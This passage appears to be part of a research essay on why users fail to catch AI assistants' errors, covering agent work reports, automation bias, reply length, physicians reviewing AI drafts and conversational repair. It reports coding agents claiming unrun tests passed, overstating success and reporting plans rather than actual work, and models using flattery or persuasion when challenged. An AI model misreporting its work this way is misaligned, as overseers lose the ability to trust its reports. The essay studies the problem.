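An assistant also can't report a problem it hasn't noticed, so r can't be higher than the chance that it notices the problem. That chance can be very low. *FeatureArc* (2026) tests AI coding agents on software features that evolve over several stages. In the stages after a failure, agents failed to notice the earlier error 94.9% of the time. If that rate applied to the manager's assistant, r would be at most about 5%, as in the last row of the table.

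An agent's report that its work passed its own tests is also weak evidence that the work is correct, even if the report is accurate. *FeatureArc* also compared groups of attempts at the same stage and found that the code passed hidden tests 52.9% of the time when the agent's final tests had succeeded and 47.9% of the time when they had failed.

### What agents leave out after hours of work

The longer an agent works alone, the more of its work a short report leaves out. Suppose the manager asks an agent to prepare reports for 14 clients, and three hours later it writes, "All 14 client reports are ready in the usual folder." For one client, it couldn't find last month's sales and used an estimate. The number 14 is useful redundancy because she can check it against her client list, but nothing in the message reveals the estimate. The agent tells her that the reports are ready and takes for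 granted that she knows the folder. Because it doesn't mention any missing figures, she will probably conclude that it found them all.

Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) write in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* that an agent has to convey, among other things, whether it achieved the goal and whether it caused side effects or changed anything in its environment. A reply like "All 14 reports are ready" covers only the goal. They treat choosing the level of detail as a separate challenge, because a user who delegates a task doesn't want to read about every step.

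*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how much of a coding agent's work appears in its final report. It used a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with agents on their own projects. A typical session contained 59 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and its final report made four claims. On average, the reports referred to 9.4% of the actions.

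The agents weren't necessarily hiding the other ten. Most users don't want to know about every file an agent opened, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say that a report covering everything would be as long as the log. They also found that reports left out almost as much when the work was good as when it was bad. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of actions left out was only 1.6 percentage points higher, so a user can't take an unusually thin report as a warning.

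Reports also tended to follow the agent's original plan when the agent had departed from it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted actions into six types and compared their order in the plan (P), the log of what the agent did (L) and the report (R). C(R, P) is the share of the report's steps that appear in the plan in the same order, and C(R, L) is the same for the log. Their index is

C(R, P) − C(R, L)

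Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test. It reads and edits the file, but then reads another file instead of running the test. It then reports an edit and a test. Both steps match the plan, so C(R, P) is 1, but only the edit matches the log, so C(R, L) is 0.5. The index is +0.5, which means the report matches the plan more closely than it matches the work the agent did.

Across all sessions with the necessary records, the median index was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But the index rose with the distance between the plan and the work (a correlation of 0.55). Where the agent strayed furthest from its plan, its report usually resembled the plan more than the work. The measure is coarse because most reports contain so few claims. If it is right, errors in reports that resemble the plan would be especially hard to catch, because a user who remembers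 the plan will find what she expected, just as a reader of the Moses question finds a familiar story.

Agents sometimes reported steps that weren't in the log. In one session, the agent wrote "All tests pass," but it had only searched the test files, not run them. In another, it said it had uploaded its changes, but the last command in the log only lists them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich decline to estimate how common such claims are, because the model they used to judge the claims agreed poorly with their own hand coding and was too lenient toward the agents.

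In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used the same collection of sessions to estimate how often agents' reports contain false or unsupported claims. One researcher compared 435 reports with the records of the work, and another verified the results. They found at least one such claim in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57.

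They also sorted 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. One agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the work to the project's main repository instead of a contributor's separate copy, where the user needed it. The tests and the upload were real, so everything the user checked in the report might have suggested success. He caught the error because the page for the proposed change still showed conflicts.

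Another agent reported that a new version of a program was "deployed and healthy." The health check was real, but it applied to the old version, which was still running. In both this case and that of the manager's spring list, accurate information about an earlier state was treated as current. These examples come from errors that users noticed, so they don't show what kinds of errors users tend to miss.

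### Information that a report mentions but doesn't convey

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, tested what a reader can learn from a coding agent's reports, because counting the actions a report leaves out doesn't show whether the reader needed them. They had the agent work on 37 programming problems in four steps (investigate, fix, test and assess the remaining risks). A model then wrote questions about the work, such as what had failed or what risks remained, and another copy of the model answered them from different amounts of material. The results cover 4,799 questions.

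| What the answering model had | Average score |
|---|---|
| The user's instructions and the agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record of the work | 92.7% |
| The agent's own working context, when asked directly | 93.6% |

The agent could answer nearly all of the questions when asked, but its reports supported only about half of the answers. To get the rest, a user would have to know what to ask. In one case, the agent had found that a password change could cause a server error for certain kinds of user accounts. Its reports didn't convey this, and a user unaware of the risk would have had no reason to ask about it.

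The gap remained for the 30 problems that the agent solved, where the final reports supported 57% of the answers and the full record supported 92%. It also remained for questions that two models had independently judged relevant to supervising the agent (55% against 91%). However, a model generated the questions, and some were about details that many users wouldn't miss, such as the names of test scripts.

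These reports weren't especially short. With the instructions, they averaged more than 6,500 characters, about two or three printed pages. A structured summary less than half as long, at about 3,000 characters, supported 45% of the answers, only seven points below the reports. This suggests that what a report includes matters at least as much as its length. When Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite the reports with access to the full record, at about the same total length, scores rose by about eight points.

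The reports often mentioned a matter but gave too little detail about it. Two people who examined a sample of 195 facts that a reader couldn't recover from the reports estimated that this happened in 55% to 59% of cases, and that the reports didn't mention the matter at all in 34% to 42%. For example, one report referred to a test with a fake database program but didn't explain that the agent had written two scripts with different purposes. Adding another bare mention didn't help the answering model, but adding evidence from the record raised its score about 19 points higher than a bare mention did.

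For a human reader, a vague mention could be better or worse than none. "Sales figures completed, with minor adjustments" might prompt the manager to ask what the adjustments were, or it might satisfy her that the agent has dealt with the matter. Xu and colleagues can't settle this, because their readers were models that had to answer a specific question. A question such as "Which figures did the agent estimate?" tells the reader that some figures were estimates, which is a hint an ordinary reader of a report doesn't get.

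### Whether users notice

Even a reader with the full record can miss a false claim. Yang and colleagues gave 409 reports, along with the records of the work, to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It flagged about 60% of the unfaithful claims and 4% of the faithful ones. A version that used their list of typical problems and checked the claims against the record flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims and 2% of the faithful ones, so knowing what can go wrong evidently helps. A person who reads only the report and isn't looking for errors would presumably catch fewer than either version.

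In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it violated a requirement but passed the checks participants had to run before handing in their work. The instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, try it with their own examples or ask the agent about it.

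Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the work met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far participants got toward fixing the defect in each case.

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked something related to the task's particular requirements | 40 |
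| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect without such a targeted check, for a total of 28. The largest drop is between the first two rows. Nearly everyone checked something, but many only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its code. In one task, the agent's program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. A test with an ordinary charge would have passed. To expose the defect, a participant had to think of refunds and try a charge followed by an equal refund, which should have left a balance of zero.

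The participants could open a written list of requirements at any time, and they knew that the checks were incomplete. A user who has sent a short request has written no such list, so she has to recall the requirements before she can notice that one is missing, which would make the task harder. But the manager knows her own clients, while the participants were working on someone else's problem, and real users may take more care when the result matters to them. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and so didn't seem to need as much effort.

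This is the most direct evidence on whether users notice an agent's errors, but it concerns defects in code. Dissanayake and colleagues didn't vary the length of the agent's messages or test whether people notice gaps in a report. An experiment could test this by giving users the same finished work with reports of different lengths, some of which leave out a known problem, and counting how many users find the problem before they accept the work.

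Participants who knew more about the subject fixed more of the silent defects. Self-rated beginners in the programming language fixed 17%, the middle group 39% and the advanced group 57%. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven members, so their rates are rough. Frequent use of AI agents had no detectable relation to success. Participants apparently didn't learn from delegating work what to look for in the result.

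## When users check an answer and when they accept it

The manager could open her sent mail, read the addresses and discover that the update went to the Denver client. That would take a minute or two, but people often skip such checks, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. According to Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, people who use automated aids tend to give the recommendations too much weight, verify less and adopt the system's errors.

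In automation bias, people either follow wrong advice or miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. The manager would be following wrong advice if the assistant proposed dropping the Denver office and she agreed. In the actual exchange, she misses the old list and the wrong Denver because the assistant didn't question either. Wrong advice would at least give her a statement to check, while omission neglect makes it hard to notice what the assistant didn't flag.

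### When a check is worth the effort

Skipping a check can be a sensible decision. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. They describe this in words, but one can write a simple version as a condition. A user checks a reply when

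q · L · h > c

Here q is her estimate of the chance that the reply is wrong, L is the loss if she misses the error, and h is the chance that a check would find it. Unlike the hit rate in the first section, which covered all wrong replies, h applies only to replies she checks. The time and effort of checking is c, in the same units as L.

Suppose L is 100, h is 0.8 and c is 3. If the manager thinks 5% of replies are wrong, she expects a check to save 4, which is more than c. If she thinks 2% are wrong, she expects it to save only 1.6, so she stops checking. The break-even point is 3.75%.

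The following table compares two assistants with these error rates. It assumes that the manager knows the rates and catches errors only by checking.

| Hypothetical example | 5% of replies wrong | 2% of replies wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving from a check | 4 | 1.6 |
| Cost of a check | 3 | 3 |
| Does she check? | Yes | No |
| Undetected errors per 1,000 replies | 10 | 20 |
| Average cost per reply, including checks and undetected errors | 4 | 2 |

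With the more accurate assistant, twice as many errors go undetected because the user no longer checks its work. She is still better off, because the effort she saves by not checking outweighs the harm from the extra undetected errors. A rise in undetected errors therefore doesn't prove that users have become careless.

However, users deciding whether to check an answer may consider only part of the loss an error would cause. If a colleague doesn't get an update, the colleague suffers most of the consequences, and the manager may never hear about it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* mentions a March 2026 paper on service workers who didn't validate AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. In such a workplace, a worker loses little by skipping a check, even if the error does customers a lot of harm.

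A check is also worth less after the mail has gone out. It might then prevent only 30 of the 100 units of loss, so the manager would need to think that at least 12.5% of replies were wrong for a check to be worth the effort. She therefore has less reason to check when an assistant carries out a short request immediately than when it gives her a draft.

### How a good record can mislead

Users rarely know an assistant's error rate, so they estimate it from experience. But they count any error they miss as a correct answer. Suppose that 5% of replies are wrong, and that the manager checks a random half of all replies and finds 80% of the errors in that half. She then finds an error in only 2% of all replies. If she takes this as the error rate, she will stop checking, although checking would still be worthwhile at the true rate of 5%.

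Once she stops checking, undetected errors rise from 30 to 50 per 1,000 replies. Her estimate may fall further, because she no longer finds any errors. She would have a reason to raise it only if an error came to light in some other way, such as through a complaint from the client.

A record can also be accurate but cover the wrong cases. Ten correct mailings from the spring list show that the assistant can send mail to that list, but they are weak evidence of what it will do after the list changes. Persistent memory may make this harder to notice, because the parts of the assistant's work that the manager sees most often, such as her preferred greeting and format, may be right every time. She could easily take them as evidence that the recipients are right too.

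The condition could plausibly cause trust to build up this way, but testing that would require following users over many sessions and counting the errors independently. Vasconcelos and colleagues didn't test it in their experiments, because they tried to keep differences in trust from affecting the results.

### Evidence that is easy to check

A reply without evidence takes more effort to check, and the check is less likely to expose an error. To check "Done," the manager has to find the sent message and compare the addresses with what she remembers. Suppose the effort is 6, in the same units as L, and the check has a 50% chance of exposing an error. With L at 100, she would check only if she thought that more than 12% of replies were wrong. If the reply gave the date of the list and named the people it had left out, the effort might fall to 0.5 and the chance of exposing an error might rise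 to 90%. The threshold would then be about 0.6%. She would check this reply even if she considered the assistant very reliable, because reading it is most of the check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested how the effort of checking an answer affects over-reliance in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, they also saw a path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could spot the mistake.

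| What the researchers changed | How often people accepted wrong suggestions |
|---|---|
| A medium maze instead of an easy one, with no path shown | More often |
| The path highlighted on the maze | Less often in the hardest mazes, with no clear difference in easy and medium ones |
| The path written out as "left, up, right" and so on | More often than with the highlighted path, and about as often as with no path |
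| The path turning blue after it crossed a wall | Never |
| A bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | Less often |

The written directions described the same path as the highlighting, but people had to trace them through the maze step by step. Adding the directions did not reduce over-reliance, even though they contained everything needed to find the mistake. This fits the complaints about long agent records in the previous section.

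The bonus result supports the other half of the account, since people took more care when a mistake cost them more. In a further study, participants also valued explanations more if they were easier to understand or were for harder mazes.

The blue path eliminated over-reliance, but only 15 people saw it. It also depended on software that had the locations of the walls. An assistant that has confused two Denvers can't highlight its own mistake. At best, it can state which Denver it chose, and the manager has to recognise that it is the wrong one. The maze task also differed from office work because participants knew an answer could be wrong and had just practised looking for errors. Users of an assistant that is right 98% of the time might pay less attention even to evidence that is easy to check.

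### Whether shorter replies make people more careful

Short replies arguably help users catch errors. They take less time to read, which makes them easier to check, and they contain less fluent text that might impress the reader. Users may stay more suspicious of a bare answer.

Some of the evidence supports this. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated how likely a model's answers were to be correct. The questions ranged from physics to trivia, and the answers came from three models that are now old. In the experiment on length, 179 of the participants saw answers in three lengths. The long answers had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and a statement of certainty, such as "I am somewhat sure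 that the answer is [A]."

People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured how often people rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time. The rate was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, and the analysis gave moderate evidence that the two did not differ.

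A long explanation lowered q, the user's estimate of the chance that the reply was wrong, without making an error easier to find. If a few persuasive sentences lowered q from 5% to 3%, the user in the example above would stop checking, even though the reply was no more likely to be correct.

However, the participants had little chance of finding errors at any length. They lacked specialist knowledge, and the researchers told those with trivia questions not to look up the answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time and ended up about as accurate as the model. A manager reading about her own mailing, by contrast, can check an extra sentence that names the recipients against what she knows.

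*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) cites a 2015 study with a similar result. Detailed explanations increased over-reliance, while less detailed ones made people distrust the model and rely more on themselves. That could help them catch errors but also lead them to reject good answers.

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested how reply length affects error detection. Twenty-four people, most of them in professional jobs, judged 15 GPT-5 replies to questions from a critical thinking test. Each reply contained step-by-step reasoning and a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven replies, the researchers had planted a wrong conclusion and left the reasoning unchanged. They divided the replies, which ranged from 42 to 150 words, into three groups by length. The table gives the estimated rates, with 95% confidence intervals for the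 first column.

| Length of reply | Wrong replies that people recognised as wrong | Correct replies that people judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 29% |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 19% |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 21% |

With short replies, people rejected correct answers about as often as wrong ones, so there is no sign that they could tell the two apart. They did best with medium-length replies, as Friedman and colleagues had predicted. The researchers' explanation is that these replies have enough structure for people to follow the reasoning without being overwhelmed.

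These differences are hard to attribute to length, though. The confidence intervals overlap, and with only seven wrong replies across three groups, each group averaged only two or three. The researchers also used whatever length GPT-5 produced for each question. If the medium-length wrong replies happened to contain the most obvious mistakes, the results would look the same. A stronger test would give different people short and long versions of the same reply.

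Even the short replies in this experiment were much longer than "Done." Participants could detect the error from the replies themselves, because the conclusion contradicted the reasoning. Some noticed this, and one wrote that "there is a switch at the end." More often, participants accepted the reasoning and then deferred to the conclusion.

The experiment also can't show whether short replies make people more or less likely to check unprompted, because participants had to judge every reply. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that a short reply leaves users less confident, but that may not be enough to make them open the sent mail. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants often treated a reply as a starting point for working out what to do next. They could look for another source on a factual question, whereas the manager can check a reply about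 the mailing only against the mailing itself.

The two studies are compatible if the effect of length depends mainly on what the extra sentences contain. Sentences that only justify an answer can make users less suspicious without exposing an error. To test this explanation, researchers would have to vary the length of replies independently of the evidence in them.

### Whether personalised replies increase acceptance

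An assistant with persistent memory can also adapt its replies to the user. If this makes the user feel close to the assistant, she might be more willing to accept its replies, much as people in the earlier experiments were more confident that they understood their spouses.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested a simple form of personalisation with 407 people in the UK. Participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier and decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and decided again. For half of the participants, the assistant mentioned their work, studies or hobbies and used analogies from them. Independently of this, half of the participants got a warm tone with greetings, praise and emojis.

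Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, depending on the version. Neither personalisation nor warmth made a detectable difference, so the assistant evidently didn't need to know anything about people to influence them. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget approved it afterwards.

Participants lost the most confidence in the experts when the assistant was neutral and made no reference to their background. Adding either personal references or warmth reduced this loss, but adding both brought it back to about the same level as with the neutral assistant. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the references may have diluted the arguments by adding about 21 words unrelated to the budget.

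These results weaken the idea that personalisation always makes people less critical. But neither the experts nor the assistant had a correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether anyone missed an error. The assistant also made its personalisation very noticeable, using openings such as "Let me explain it based on your background in" followed by the person's field. An assistant that applies the right format without mentioning it, after months of shared work, might have a different effect.

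Yazan and colleagues also cite findings that suggest the type of personalisation matters. In one study, explanations that matched people's criteria for a decision made them agree with an AI system's advice more often in two of three tasks. In another, people relied less on a model that used their group's way of speaking. Memory can give an assistant both a user's criteria and her way of speaking, so it is hard to predict how memory will affect acceptance overall.

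Knowing more about AI may not protect users from an assistant's errors. Participants who rated themselves as more familiar with AI terms trusted the assistant's competence less, yet were more likely to follow its advice. This was a correlation based on self-ratings, and those who felt knowledgeable may simply have been more confident in their judgement.

### How over-reliant users work

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded what people do while they accept or correct errors. They planted plausible mistakes in an assistant based on GPT-4 and asked 77 people from two universities to work with it. A browser extension logged actions such as scrolling, typing, copying and pasting.

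| Task, with 15 minutes for each attempt | Planted mistakes | How the researchers measured over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking with convincing reasons | How much worse people did with the assistant than without it |
| Summarise a 700-word scientific article | 11 altered details | Share of the mistakes left in the summary |
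| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices | Share of the mistakes left in the plan |

The researchers then looked for action patterns common among people with high or low over-reliance. In the trip planning task, people who kept many mistakes typically copied or pasted five or six times within a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept few did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards. In the summary task, the more careful users moved the cursor to particular places and changed individual words, while over-reliant users scrolled quickly to the start or end of a document and moved large blocks of text.

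The groups also differed in what they did before they saw an answer. In the summary and trip planning tasks, none of the patterns linked to high over-reliance began with a period of reading the instructions. One careful participant already had an idea of what to write and adapted the assistant's answers to fit it. This may matter for short requests, because a user who forwards a task in a few words and waits for the result may not have read it closely enough to have expectations to compare the reply with.

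In the survival task, careful users read the assistant's answer and then ranked the items themselves. Over-reliant users went back to the answer for one item after another, switching pages three or four times within ten seconds. Some of them said the answers had seemed fairly accurate, so they kept most of the assistant's ranking. They apparently took the plausible parts of an answer as evidence for the rest.

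Nine suspicious participants in the survival task paused for a long time before typing a question to the assistant. Surprisingly, this pattern appeared only with high over-reliance. Some participants asked sensible questions, such as "But there is no air on the moon?", yet still accepted the wrong ranking. One said they had discussed the disagreement with the assistant "and it convinced me."

Asking the assistant is an easy way to check an answer, but it may be unlikely to reveal the error. It was especially unlikely in this experiment because the researchers had instructed the model to defend its mistakes. Assistants can also argue without being told to. Axios describes a Harvard study in which professionals from the Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they objected, the more the model used persuasion techniques such as flattery. If the manager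 asked "Did you leave out Denver?", the assistant could truthfully answer "Yes" without helping her find the mistake.

Liu and colleagues' findings are correlations, so copying a paragraph may not cause people to miss errors. Someone who is short of time or not very interested in the task may both copy more and check less. The researchers also set the time limits so that people would need the assistant's help, which left less time for checking. They looked for many possible patterns in the logs, and some of those they report came from small groups. The patterns are therefore better evidence of how over-reliance can look than of what causes it.

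### How doctors review AI drafts

Doctors know the subject and have a reason to check an AI's answer, since a mistake could harm a patient. A 2025 study by Biro and colleagues examined whether 20 primary care physicians would correct errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. The physicians reviewed replies to 18 messages and could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors.

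*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, PcMED Project's summary of the study, reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. For each of the four faulty drafts, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error, and only one physician corrected all four. By the measure in the first section, the hit rate was about 33% and the error rate 22%, so roughly 15% of replies would have gone out with an error.

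Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use. In this case, a favourable impression was not evidence of having checked well. Most of the physicians had just approved several faulty replies without knowing it, and would have counted these as successes when judging how reliable the drafts were.

The study did not compare its results with replies that the physicians wrote from scratch, which might also have contained errors. It was a simulation, so a mistake would not have harmed a patient. The summary gives no false-alarm rate. The drafts were complete messages to patients, unlike an assistant's short report on its own work.

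*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, reports that clinicians in real-world trials used few of the drafts, and that nearly all of those they used needed editing. One of these trials, by Tai-Seale and colleagues, examined 10,679 replies. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that physicians with access to drafts in that trial spent more time reading and no less time replying, and sent longer messages. They kept the drafts' pleasantries but substantially changed the rest.

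These trials suggest that doctors take more care when the patients are real, but the trials can't show how many errors doctors catch, because nobody planted a known number of mistakes. A doctor who rewrites half of a draft may still overlook a wrong dose in the other half.

Checking a draft also takes up some of the time that the draft is supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, and compared AI-generated replies with real ones. It concluded that physicians may spend more time editing the AI's replies than they would spend writing their own. Where that is true, a doctor saves time only by correcting less than the draft requires. A hospital that introduces drafts to save time could therefore encourage doctors to skip the checks that safety depends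 on.

Omissions are a particular problem in medical notes. In a Yale School of Medicine study reported by Axios, first-year medical students used AI-generated drafts to revise clinical notes. The AI notes often left out important details, such as how long a patient had had a symptom, but the students generally maintained the quality of their notes. Two thirds found the AI notes helpful as a first draft, while 21% thought the tool might make it harder for them to learn to write a good note.

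The students were revising their own notes, which probably helped. Someone who has recorded that a cough lasted three weeks can see that the AI draft doesn't mention it. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study started with the AI's version, as the manager does when she reads "Done." The two studies differ in too many other ways to show that having notes first explains the results. To test this directly, researchers could have some doctors make brief notes before seeing a draft and others start with the draft, then count how many of the same planted omissions each group caught.

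## Why misunderstandings in a chat often go uncorrected

If the manager had said "leave out Denver" to a colleague across the desk, the colleague could have asked, "The office or the client?" This question starts a repair, and a one-word answer completes it. In the Denver exchange, either side could have started a repair, but the assistant didn't ask and the manager didn't object, so the misunderstanding went uncorrected. Studies of people and of chat logs give some idea of how often each side starts a repair.

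### How people repair misunderstandings in talk

*Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) examined recordings of relatives and friends chatting in 12 languages, including English, Mandarin and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation, listeners signalled a problem with what someone had just said 2,053 times, about once every 1.4 minutes.

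In all 12 languages, listeners mostly did this in one of three ways:

- "Huh?" tells the speaker that something went wrong but not what.
- "Which Denver?" asks about one part of the message.
- "You mean the client?" offers an interpretation that the speaker only has to confirm.

When asking for clarification, people tended to be as specific as they could. They said "Huh?" more often when there was noise or when they were busy with something else. About half of the requests repeated some or all of the speaker's words, which helps show where the trouble lies. On average, a request and its answer together were no longer than the remark they fixed.

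Chats with an assistant shouldn't be expected to match this rate. Some of the repairs dealt with words that people hadn't heard properly, which doesn't happen with typed text. The count also leaves out misunderstandings that nobody signalled.

People don't always put their confusion into words. *Behavioral dynamics of conversation, (mis)communication and coordination in noisy environments* notes that listeners often let a problem pass and rely on context to work out what the speaker meant. They may also signal trouble with a movement of the head or a "freeze look," in which they hold still and wait. Text chat removes these cues. The assistant can't see the manager frown at "Done," and the manager gets no puzzled look to show her that "Denver" was unclear.

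It is also easy to abandon a repair halfway in a written exchange. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* reports that users often start repairs that nobody completes. An assistant will nearly always answer a question, but the user may have left by the time it asks one. If the manager sends her request and closes the window, she might not see the assistant's question, "Which Denver?", until the afternoon.

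### When people don't notice that a chat makes no sense

A misunderstanding can't be corrected until someone notices it. *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?* (Galantucci and Roberts, 2014) describes an experiment that tested whether people notice an obvious problem. Pairs of students chatted by instant message for 15 minutes about a cartoon of five famous people. Four times, for 30 seconds each, the software secretly connected them to members of another pair, who were discussing a cartoon of different people. The messages still appeared under the label "Partner."

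Afterwards, the researchers told participants that half of them had received some messages meant for someone else, when in fact all of them had. The researchers offered participants $3 for correctly saying whether they had received any. They also ran a few chats without crossed messages to see how often people would wrongly suspect a mix-up.

| Task in Galantucci and Roberts | Recognised that their chat had been crossed | Wrongly thought so in an ordinary chat |
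|---|---|---|
| Find differences in the cartoon's colours | 11 of 19 (58%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Choose which of the famous people to spend a day with | 10 of 15 (67%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |

These figures leave out six people in the crossed chats whose answers contradicted each other. Across the two tasks, participants had a hit rate of 62% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, so many of those who answered correctly may have guessed. When Galantucci and Roberts counted only the chats with obvious signs of crossing, such as a sudden mention of someone who wasn't in the cartoon, 27% to 33% of participants still missed the crossing.

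The transcripts usually contained enough evidence to show that a conversation had been crossed. Four judges read them knowing that some were crossed, and misclassified only one of the 20 crossed transcripts from the first task and four of the 20 from the second. The participants had no such warning and were busy with the cartoon. They may also have explained away odd messages, because people expect what a partner says to be relevant.

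The groups were small, and the participants were talking to strangers rather than to AI systems, which people may trust less. But a question about a person who isn't in the picture is stranger than anything in the Denver exchange. If people can overlook such a question, it is unsurprising that they overlook a reply that fits what they asked for.

### Less effort with an artificial partner

Users who do notice a misunderstanding may not bother to correct it. *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents* (Corti and Gillespie, 2016) describes an experiment in which all participants talked to Cleverbot, a chatbot that often gave strange replies. Some typed to it and read its replies on a screen. Others spoke to a person who heard the replies through an earpiece and repeated them aloud. In each group, the researchers told some participants that the words came from a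 chatbot and let the rest believe they came from a person.

People were less likely to try to clear up a misunderstanding if they knew the words came from a chatbot, and also if they read them on a screen. The second result is less certain. *Altercations with A.I. or correcting a chat bot*, a summary from the researchers' own department at LSE, says that the presence of a person made no difference, which contradicts the paper's abstract. The group that read from a screen also typed their replies, while the group that faced a person spoke, and typing a correction takes more effort.

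Someone who uses an assistant usually knows it is a machine and reads its replies on a screen, so both findings would predict fewer repairs. But Cleverbot was a poor conversation partner, and people may have thought correcting it was pointless. Current assistants can often make good use of a correction, so users might correct them more readily, unless they have had an experience like that of the people in the basket game who stopped asking GPT-5.2 questions.

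People may also say less to an artificial teammate when they most need to coordinate. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) had teams of three steer a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. Each member controlled a different part of the steering and saw only part of the surroundings. Ten teams had three participants. In the other 12, two participants worked with "Alice," a human expert whom the researchers described as an advanced AI agent that could understand and talk to them.

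The teams with Alice talked less overall than the human teams. As the rings got smaller and the task harder, talk increased slightly in the human teams and decreased in the teams with Alice. The human teams also steered through more rings, although the difference was not significant at the easy level. Alice was actually a human expert, so believing they had an AI teammate may have been enough to make people talk less. However, the expert knew the task and had trained to behave consistently, so Alice may also have acted differently from an ordinary participant.

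The study by Qin and colleagues supports the idea that people talk less to an AI teammate, but not that this made them fly worse. They suggest that reduced communication may have contributed to the lower scores, but the human teams did better even in the rounds that banned all talk, and allowing teams to speak freely didn't significantly change their scores. The study also involved second-by-second spoken coordination, which is quite different from typing a request and waiting for a reply.

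### How often assistants ask

An assistant can also start a repair by asking what the user meant. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in conversations from Microsoft's Bing Chat and in WildChat, a public collection from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. The comparison was MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person played the assistant. A language model labelled each turn, and on a sample its labels agreed reasonably well with those of three of the researchers.

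| Behaviour in Shaikh and colleagues | AI assistant | Person playing the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's turns that clarify something | 2% | 2% |
| User's turns that clarify something | 6% | 3% |
| User's follow-up questions for each one from the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |
| Assistant's turns that answer more than the user asked | 45% | 5% |
| User's turns that correct the assistant or reword a request | about 23% | about 7% |

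Shaikh and colleagues report that language models were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification, but that figure compares the AI assistants with their own users. People who played the assistant started clarifications just as rarely as the AI systems did, so the result doesn't show that a human assistant would have asked "which Denver?" more often. The difference is much clearer for follow-up questions. Relative to their users, people playing the assistant asked for further information far more often than the AI systems, which tended to give a long answer covering several possibilities.

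When a request is ambiguous, an assistant can sometimes give a longer answer that covers both meanings instead of asking which one the user intended. If someone asks for "a story plan" and gets both a story and a plan, they can use the one they wanted. This doesn't work for actions, because an assistant can't both send the client an update and not send it.

The last row shows that users corrected AI assistants more often than human ones. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Corti and Gillespie's finding, because the row measures corrections per turn, not per misunderstanding. The AI assistants may have given users more to correct, whereas Corti and Gillespie used the same chatbot in every condition. All of these comparisons are also rough because the collections contain different kinds of tasks.

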